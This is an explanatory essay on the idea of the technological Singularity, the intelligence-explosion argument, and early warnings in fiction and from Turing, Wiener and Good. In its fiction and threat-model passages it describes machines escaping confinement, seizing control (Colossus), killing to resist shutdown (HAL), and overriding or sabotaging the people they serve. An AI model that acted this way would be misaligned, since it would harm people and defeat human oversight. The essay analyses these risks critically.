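# The Singularity and early warnings about reaching it unprepared

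## What the Singularity is and what the warning claims

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which people can no longer predict or control technological progress, usually because machines have become more intelligent than they are. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the term its modern use in 1983 and again in 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

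Some of the people who took the idea seriously also warned that humanity could suffer a disaster, perhaps a permanent one, if it reached this point unprepared. The idea and the warning need separate arguments. People use "the Singularity" to mean several different things, which has made both less clear.

### Three meanings of the word

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had founded an institute to work on the subject, divided people who use the word "Singularity" into three schools. The first defines it as accelerating change. In this view, technology feeds on itself, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. The school's bolder members hold that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil belongs to this school. His 2005 book, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*,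 defines the Singularity as "a future period" of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

Vinge's school describes the Singularity as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does; by the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what a mind far above the human level will do with the world. Taken strictly, this argument makes the future after such a mind completely unpredictable. Vinge (1998) made a milder claim in *Singularity*, a reply to critics on a mailing list, where he spoke only of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The difference matters for the warning because people who could know nothing about what lies beyond the horizon would have no reason to prefer one way of preparing to another. In his 1993 paper, which circulated online as *Vernor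 Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge asked whether people could guide events if they could not avoid them, a question that makes sense only if some prediction is possible.

The third meaning is an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 term for rapid growth in machine intelligence once machines design better machines. Human brains have produced all technology so far. If technology starts to produce better brains, those brains can produce better technology in turn. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

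These three ideas support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, conflict in their bold forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting past Vinge's horizon and assuming that smarter-than-human designers would not change the trend.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term. Besides the three above, they are self-improving technology in general, the mere arrival of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis of growing complexity, progress that becomes infinite in finite time (which few people, if any, find plausible), and the inflexion point where progress stops accelerating and starts to slow. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, still count nine.

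In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argued that all careful accounts of the Singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But Eden also distinguished a Singularity of artificial minds, which writers usually describe as a threat, from a Singularity of enhanced human beings, which they usually describe as a triumph. In some of their quarrels, enthusiasts and worriers were picturing different futures.

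The warning is mainly about the intelligence explosion, and about machines more than enhanced humans. The philosopher David Chalmers also treats the explosion as the core sense of "Singularity". In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he sets aside both the loose sense of rapid change and the strict sense in which something goes to infinity. It still helps to keep two terms, because the Singularity is the point at which people can no longer follow or steer events, and an intelligence explosion is the mechanism that would take them there.

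The ambiguity persists in 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that Altman means a gradual transformation that begins while people remain in control, whereas Kurzweil's version involves an unmistakable break. In August, Axios noted in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which does the same in turn. People still chose the research goals and checked the results. Altman may well be right in the sense of accelerating change, but that would leave open whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

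### The argument for an explosion

In plain terms the argument has four premises.

1. People can build machines that are as good as human designers.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at intellectual tasks will surpass them at design as well.
3. A machine that designs better than its makers can build one that designs better still, and so can each of its successors.
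4. The gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.

If all four hold and nothing interrupts the sequence, it leads to superintelligence, though definitions differ on how intelligent a system must be to qualify. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Chalmers sets a much higher bar, requiring a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

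Chalmers offers two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument gives a date, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

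More of the dispute concerns the last premise. Chalmers illustrates how the argument could fail by supposing that a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would improve on the one before, but the total gain would never get much past 20 percent. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the returns don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects the gains to last. He adds that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects.

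The returns may also depend on what is being improved. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs, or chip production. New software can be tried out much faster than a new chip factory, so software progress could accelerate on its own while chip production lags behind.

The argument also doesn't depend on there being a single thing called intelligence. Chalmers shows that any ability will do, provided that having more of it makes a system better at building systems with still more of it. Programming is a natural candidate. Which other abilities would improve along with programming skill is a separate and difficult question, since scientific ability might improve while wisdom might not.

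Chalmers also qualifies every step with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps capable designers from using their capacity, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision to stop. He considers decisions the most likely kind. On his account, people might choose to prevent an explosion, which is a weaker conclusion than many enthusiasts drew. The explosion he describes is also less sudden than they supposed. He writes that one stage follows "soon after" another, meaning within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

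### The four claims of the warning

None of these premises is about harm. Chalmers lists an end to poverty, a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race among the possible results of an explosion. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, treats "Explosion", "Unfriendliness" and "Inevitability" as separate theses, each with its own supporting arguments. The early writers' warning divides slightly differently, into claims about speed, aims, lead time and competition.

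Part of the warning is that events could move faster than people can respond. Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff", which is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. Sandberg also distinguishes a local takeoff, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy rises together. A fast local takeoff would leave everyone else no time to object. But some human responses are so slow that even a slower takeoff could outpace them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote in August 2026 that AI is advancing faster than political, economic and legal institutions were designed to cope with. The Axios article that quoted him also included the counterpoint that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because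 companies have to reorganise their work and people have to decide what to trust.

According to the warning, a capable machine will not share human aims unless somebody makes it share them. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers, or humanity, intend. Those aims can differ, and Burden and colleagues allow that a system may be aligned with one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Nearly all the serious accounts, according to Eden, locate the danger in indifference and reject the picture, familiar from films, of a machine that hates people. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He would not expect humans to survive it in the long run.

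Whether this claim is true depends partly on the old philosophical question of whether reason determines what one values. David Hume held that it does not, so a being of any intelligence could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion would also be a moral explosion, and the machines could be trusted to be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. The warning still applies under this uncertainty, because a builder who relies on Kant's view and is wrong may not get a second attempt.

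If machines do not acquire good aims by themselves, someone has to work out how to instil them, and the claim about lead time is that this work takes long and must come first. One reason to expect it to be slow is that getting the first machine's values right is not enough. Chalmers observes that those values have to survive every later round of redesign, and that in a crisis a machine might build its successor too quickly to get the values right. The reason to do the work beforehand is that correction afterwards may be impossible. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape from confinement almost certainly would.

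A fair reply is that nobody can learn much about a machine that does not yet exist. Chalmers' proposals partly address this. He would keep early systems in simulated worlds, study them there, and give them a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. This would give people time to prepare during the takeoff, but only if the takeoff is slow or someone can hold it back. The case for preparing decades ahead is therefore much stronger for people who expect a fast takeoff than for those who expect a slow one.

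The claim about competition is that rivals have reason not to wait. Fisher and Severini find it in Vinge's 1993 paper, where the human desire for advantage is one of the forces driving events, along with accelerating technology and the intelligence explosion. They propose to call this force a "competition explosion". Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed these matters with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Somebody asked whether the American government might try to prevent such machines because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

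Together, the claims describe an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some matter more than others. If machines acquired good aims by default, the danger of a machine pursuing its own ends would disappear, though speed and rivalry would still be disruptive and people could still misuse the machines.

### Accepting one and rejecting the other

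Many enthusiasts accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion, or something like it, but rejected the warning. Burden and colleagues contrast Vinge, who wrote of possible human extinction, with Kurzweil, who was far more confident that people would keep control. His confidence came partly from expecting humans and machines to merge. If superintelligent beings are enhanced people, they may well start out with human values. Chalmers makes a similar point in favour of copying or enhancing human brains, but cautions that non-human AI could easily arrive first. Altman's optimism in 2026 is different, because he expects superintelligent AI itself to be "hugely positive".

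One can also accept much of the warning without expecting an intelligence explosion. Sandberg describes a simple model, which he credits to Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate with no feedback. Observers barely notice the progress while the machines are far below them. Then the machines cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one, and the change looks like a sudden leap. In such a world, people could still face capable systems whose aims they had not learned to set, built by firms that were afraid of one another. They would have more time to correct mistakes, which would weaken the claims about speed and lead time but not those about aims and competition.

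### What "unprepared" and "reckless" mean

Reaching the Singularity unprepared means building machines that humans may be unable to control before anyone has a reliable way to give them acceptable aims, or before governments and other institutions can act in time if something goes wrong. "Unprepared" describes the state of the world at that point and does not imply that anyone behaved badly. Even a careful civilisation could arrive unprepared if the technical problem were hard enough.

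People can be reckless in two ways, which call for different remedies. A careless builder could have seen the danger but doesn't look for it, or sees it and ignores it. Argument and evidence may correct this. Other builders see the danger and would rather go slowly, but press on because a competitor will otherwise get there first. Further argument does little for them because they are already convinced. An agreement that also binds the competitor would help, as would an authority able to impose one. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of recklessness, because a careless builder can always blame competition from a rival.

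In September 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known figures in AI research, in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. The company scientists who signed the warning are aware of the danger, and an appeal to governments is what one would expect from people who doubt that a single company can solve the problem by slowing down. However, Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to be first, so a government that accepts the warning may conclude that it should try to win the race.

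## Stories of machines that outgrow their makers, 1863 to 1968

Writers of satire, plays and magazine stories published several parts of the warning long before modern computers existed. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to the British industrial revolution. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had the narrator of a novel marvel at machines making machines. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then offered a way to think about where such machines might lead, and someone used it for that purpose within four years.

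### Succession

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who had arrived in New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin soon afterwards.

Butler's letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full, begins by comparing how fast living things and machines had developed. Animals and plants had developed slowly, while machinery had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, in almost no time by comparison. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would one day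 stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people.

The machines in Butler's letter feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, although Pessimists Archive introduces them as hostile successors. They treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their young, and Butler suggests that humans may well be better off as domestic animals than they were in the wild. This kindness could end if machines ever acquired reproductive organs of their own, and Butler observes that people have an interest in giving them some. He ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and says that anyone who calls this impossible only proves that people are already slaves.

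Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that he twice rewrote and enlarged the letter, and the second version became part of that novel in 1872. The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds an isolated, civilised country whose people are frightened and angry when they see his watch. They keep old machines only in museums. Centuries earlier, a learned man's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", had convinced the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

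Blank quotes the treatise at length in *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*, and the treatise makes a better argument than the letter. Its author compares machines, which need human help to reproduce, to red clover, which needs the bumblebee. Nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The author says "I fear none of the existing machines", and sees the danger in how fast they are turning into something else. The treatise also includes an early version of the claim about lead time. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would bring anarchy and hunger. If that is right, stopping does more harm with every year of delay, and a society that waits for clear proof of danger may find that it can no longer act without causing a disaster.

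Butler also argued the opposite case. In an 1865 letter he described machines as extensions of the human body that make people more capable, and he included this view in *Erewhon*. This view resembles Kurzweil's later hope that humans and machines will merge.

Some reviewers thought Butler wrote the machine chapters of *Erewhon* to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied it, saying that he admired Darwin deeply, and called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. Because he presented the reasoning at least partly as an example of bad reasoning, the chapters are poor evidence that Victorians saw the danger coming. The worry itself could still be sound, and Alan Turing took it seriously enough to mention *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk on machines taking control.

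In Butler's version the machines take over gradually and without bloodshed, whereas in the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, first performed in 1921, they kill nearly everyone. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, traces "robot" to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Čapek's robots are made of a synthetic living substance, and an engineer has left out whatever does not help them work. A factory on a remote island sells them by the thousand to replace human workers, and governments use them as soldiers. Human beings, no longer needed for work, stop having children.

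Helena, the wife of the factory's general manager, pities the robots and persuades a scientist named Gall to make some of them more human. He secretly alters a few hundred, and these lead a worldwide revolt. The robots spare one man, a builder called Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. By then Helena has burned the only copies of the formula for making robots, so they cannot replace themselves and will die out within twenty years. In the epilogue two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

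While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his own alterations, and Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends. Busman, who keeps the accounts, answers Gall that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots, and says they were bound to become stronger than people some day and the company did all it could to bring that day closer. He thinks the management had no choice, because "it's the demand that controls the output". His argument is close to the claim about competition, though later writers attributed the pressure to rival laboratories and states rather than customers. The managers' response to the first news of revolt fits his account well. They decide to expand production, with a factory in every country making robots that will hate all foreign robots, so that the robots can never again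 unite.

Taylor and Dorin note that, of the early writers they survey, only Čapek gives much attention to whether people could control the machines' reproduction. The others mostly treat the rise of the machines as inevitable. Čapek's robots cannot multiply without a secret formula, but by the time this limit takes effect, almost no people are left to benefit from it.

### Machines that design better machines

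Butler's machines improve because people improve them. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata", which an American magazine published in 1929, machines design their own offspring and no longer need people to improve them. The process accelerates in "The Last Evolution" (1932) by John W. Campbell, later an influential science fiction editor. In that story, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines respond by designing a superintelligent machine, which begins further rounds of design. The last machine in the series defeats the invaders, but too late to save the humans.

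Campbell described recursive self-improvement more plainly in "The Machine" (1935), thirty years before Good named the intelligence explosion. In the story, the inhabitants of a distant planet build machines that can think and put them to work on scientific problems, including how to build a better thinking machine. The machine given that problem makes slow progress at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly".

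Campbell gives no reason to expect the acceleration. His machines think without rest and forget nothing useful, which explains why they would make progress but not why each improvement should make the next one easier. A story in which the machine improved quickly, ran into harder and harder problems and then slowed down would have been just as consistent. Chalmers' example of shrinking gains describes that case, and we can't determine from fiction which of the two would happen.

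Campbell's Machine looks after people so well that they lose their intelligence and their ability to take care of themselves, and they begin to treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves. E. M. Forster had described a similar decline in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people live underground, depend on a global machine for everything, and die when its repair system breaks down. In both stories a benevolent and obedient machine does serious damage by being so reliable that human skill seems unnecessary.

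### Rules that go wrong

One answer to such worries is to give machines rules. Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Asimov used the laws mainly to write stories about what happens when sensible rules are applied in unforeseen situations, though people still cite them as if he had offered them as a solution.

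"Runaround" takes place on Mercury, where two men will die unless a robot called Speedy fetches them some selenium. They give the order casually, so the second law exerts only a weak pull. Speedy is also an expensive model, so his makers have strengthened the third law. He approaches the selenium pool until a danger near it makes the two pulls balance, then circles the pool at that distance. One of the men gets him back by walking into danger himself, which makes the first law override the others. Speedy obeys the laws throughout, and the trouble comes from the strengths that people gave to the second and third laws, each reasonable on its own.

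In a later Asimov story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines run the world's economy. They reason that the first law must protect humanity as a whole and that humanity would suffer without them, so they arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them. Nobody comes to much harm, but people have lost control of their own future because the machines followed an arguably correct reading of the law.

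Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) takes the same problem further. Humanoid machines arrive in an ordinary town and offer their services under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Almost anything can do harm, so they take away cars, tools and dangerous sports. They count unhappiness as harm too, and operate on the brains of people who resist. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, credits the story with two points that researchers rediscovered decades later: human values are complex, so a short rule leaves most of them out, and a machine can satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its makers would have hated, which Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation".

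Williamson's inventor built the humanoids after a terrible war, to stop people from destroying one another. He protected the directive against tampering because he did not trust anyone to leave it alone, and when he sees what he has done, he cannot change it either. Chalmers later stressed that a machine's values have to survive every round of redesign. The inventor made his machines' values permanent before he had found out whether those values were any good. The story supports the claim about lead time better than most others of the period. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used it as an example in 1984 when he wrote about machines that misunderstand their makers' wishes.

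### The arms race and the ban

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) combines machine self-improvement with military rivalry. Near the end of a long war between East and West, the Western side builds autonomous killer robots to avoid losing. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near, so the designers leave them to reproduce by themselves, and the robots begin to design new kinds.

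In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, which can react faster than any human commander and will never panic. The builders seal it off so that nobody can interfere with it. Soon after they switch it on, Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine. The two computers start to communicate, and soon the scientists can't follow their exchanges. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it, then take control of the world. Each government had given up control out of a reasonable fear that slower human decisions might lose a war.

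C. Maxwell Cade made the case in a non-fiction book of the same year, which Muehlhauser quotes. Building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, he argued, so a country that paid for one would want to use it fully, including for national policy decisions. The government would then have to either restrict the machine's information and get worse advice, or leave it unrestricted and in effect hand over the country. But a country under such guidance would rise to world domination, so its rivals would have to choose between surrendering to their own machines and submitting to a foreign one. Cade expected the process to end in a single authority over the Earth. He thought that if the West refused to build the machine, some people more used to dictatorship would.

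Cade argues more convincingly that governments would start a race than that it would end in a world dictatorship. He assumes that the machine's advice gives a decisive advantage, that a government cannot accept some advice and check the rest, and that rivals cannot reach an agreement. If any of these is wrong, a race could still take place without leading to a world dictatorship. His dilemma about information is more convincing. A government that must review every recommendation gives up some of the advantage that made it want the machine, and in a close contest it will be tempted to review less.

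In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people rose against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots thousands of years before the story begins, in a crusade known as the Butlerian Jihad. Blank takes the name as an allusion to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. The crusade lasted 93 years by the dates in Herbert's glossary and left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." People in this world travel between the stars without pocket calculators. Herbert's reason for the revolt differs from Butler's. People had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people who owned machines had enslaved them.

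Neither Butler nor Herbert had to explain how a ban could survive a competitor like the ones in Cade's book, because mountains cut Erewhon off from other countries and the religious prohibition in *Dune* extends across the whole known human world. Both authors in effect gave their societies the enforcement that real governments lack. Their stories help show that a ban would last only if nearly everyone accepted it and kept accepting it long after the original danger had been forgotten.

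### HAL

The best-remembered machine from these stories is probably HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and speaks in a calm, courteous voice. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. When two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other astronaut back into the ship. He gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts down HAL's higher functions one by one while it pleads with him.

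Jordan places HAL among the descendants of *R.U.R.*, in a line of servants ready to turn on their masters. The film allows that reading, but Clarke's novel of the same name explains HAL's behavior differently. HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. It breaks down under the conflict, and when the crew threaten to disconnect it, it defends itself and the mission. On this account, HAL is closer to Speedy circling the selenium pool than to Čapek's rebels. Audiences mostly remembered a computer that turned murderous, and the popular version of the story left out the badly chosen instructions.

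### Fiction as evidence

In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky objected to the use of such stories. When he raised the subject of advanced AI, people often answered by mentioning *The Terminator* or Asimov's robots, as if these were past cases to learn from. Few of them literally believed the films, but people tend to start from a vivid example and adjust too little from it, even when they know it is fiction. A forecaster should spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to pick one and fill it with details. Each detail makes the story less likely to come true but more convincing.

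Drama adds its own bias, because a plot needs a struggle that either side might win. Machines in fiction therefore tend to have enemies, resentments and a weakness that the hero can find. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people and won in an afternoon would leave no room for that struggle. In 2018 the Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* found that popular stories in English lean towards extreme hopes or extreme fears, and towards machines with humanlike bodies. Taylor and Dorin concede that the works they survey may have a dystopian bias, and mention that young white men wrote most of them. Agreement among these authors is therefore weak evidence, especially since they read one another. Forster, for example, acknowledged Butler's influence.

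Readers who treat *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* as a forecast credit Čapek with a belief he rejected. In a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or rebel, which he found insulting to life. He pointed out that his own robots were products of chemistry, and said he had written the play partly to protest his contemporaries' superstitious faith in machinery. According to an online guide to the play, he had also complained that critics gave the robots too much attention, since he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

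A story can put forward a possibility nobody had considered, and sometimes that is enough for an argument. An engineer might claim that a machine ordered to protect people must be safe. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" refutes this general claim with a coherent case in which the machines follow their orders and the result is terrible. The events never happened, but they don't need to have happened, any more than those in a philosopher's thought experiment. Good defended science fiction on related grounds, and Vinge worked out some of his ideas in novels before he argued for them in a paper. *Colossus* cannot show in the same way that an arms race will happen, because that is a question of likelihood, which has to be judged from arguments such as Cade's and from how governments actually behave.

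Three months before "Darwin among the Machines", *The Press* printed a letter about Darwin's forerunners, signed "A. M.". Butler may well have written it, and it now appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*. The letter compares a speculation to the view of a man who has climbed to a high place and sees something far off that he cannot fully make out, but says a theory requires looking long and steadily until it is clear what is there. It adds that great theories usually grow out of earlier speculations that were partly wrong and were ridiculed, perhaps deservedly.

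## Turing, Wiener and Good on machines taking control, 1951 to 1998

After the Second World War, some people working on early computers began to treat Butler's speculation as a practical question. They were repeatedly reassured that a computer can only do what somebody has told it to do. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a 1946 letter to *The Times* in which the mathematician Douglas Hartree made this point against loose talk of an "electronic brain". Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all found this reassurance misleading, and each asked what would happen once machines did things that nobody had foreseen. Wiener urged caution, but Good thought for most of his life that people should move quickly.

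### Turing on the radio

Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and had broken German codes during the war. In 1951 he gave two BBC radio talks about thinking machines. One of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was broadcast on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that people could build such machines and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

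Turing's machines get ahead of people by gathering experience that is not lost through death. None of them designs a better machine, so his argument does not involve an intelligence explosion. He also does not explain why machines that are cleverer than people would govern them. His remark about employment may partly explain it. Turing expected intellectuals to worry about losing their jobs, and told them they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". People who depend on advice they can barely understand have already lost a good deal of control, even if they keep the right to refuse it.

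In the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared the danger to that of pigs or rats overtaking humans, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

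Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant these predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot read them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about AI, though with a serious edge. The same question came up in 1949, when Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. The *British Medical Journal* suggested that he was probably not being entirely serious.

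Gonçalves argues that Turing was writing satire with a serious point. The best evidence is that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, for very different audiences. In a 1947 lecture he told mathematicians that a new computer would replace its "masters", who planned its work, as well as the "servants" who fed it cards. The masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1950 paper he described a "heads in the sand" objection, raised by people who find the consequences of thinking machines so dreadful that they hope such machines are impossible. He expected it mostly from intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. Gonçalves concludes that Turing looked forward to seeing such people humbled. On this reading, he hoped that machines brought up like children, by individuals rather than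 states or large companies, would spread power more evenly.

The repetition is good evidence that Turing believed machines could surpass people. It is weaker evidence about his target, because in the radio talk the whole species feels humbled, and he called the prospect a danger that "can give us anxiety". Either way, he was forecasting more than warning. He asked nobody to prepare, and the only safeguard he mentioned was the power switch.

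### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in a conversation about technology in general, not thinking machines. In a 1958 tribute to his late friend von Neumann, Ulam recalled their talking about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it was making to human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

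Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Vinge's reading seems right, and in the terms Yudkowsky later used, von Neumann belongs to the school of accelerating change. The remark is a friend's memory of one conversation and contains no mechanism, date or claim that the change would be bad, though writers often present it as an early warning about AI.

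### Wiener on purposes and speed

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He complained that the public had "pooh-poohed" Butler's prediction because of this belief, without understanding how modern machines worked.

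Wiener's example was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, calculates which weights would best have matched the wins, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had written the method for changing the weights, but had not chosen the final weights and could not have predicted them.

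Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does. But if understanding takes longer than the operation, their criticism may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant", just as a driver may see a wall but hit it before he can brake. Control, he argued, requires information as well as the power to act. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, Turing's power switch would let people turn a machine off, but they might not know until too late that they should.

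The delay would matter less if the machine were doing what people wanted. Wiener thought it often would not be, and compared it to magic in old stories that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's modern example was a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. Its owner may go bankrupt, left with bottles he cannot sell, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A more alarming example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

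Wiener drew a rule from these cases for any machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable to interrupt. Its users "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they give it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Asimov and Williamson had told stories about this problem, and Wiener stated it in general terms. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, so doubts about an intelligence explosion don't weaken it. He expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time.

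Wiener also made a weaker argument. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters. The comparison is misleading because the Greek had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him. A machine has to get its purposes from somewhere, and Wiener's point about wishes explains much better how they could turn out wrong.

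### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September with an article he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel could imagine programs that rewrite their own rules, and even a machine that designs a more capable successor. But he argued that somebody would first have to instruct the machine how to proceed, and that no amount of such elaboration would give it a will.

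Wiener and Samuel could both appeal to Samuel's checkers program. It did only what Samuel had programmed it to do, which was to play to win, but it beat him with moves he had not foreseen. The saying that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true in the sense that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and its data, but it does not mean that the programmer knows what he has put in.

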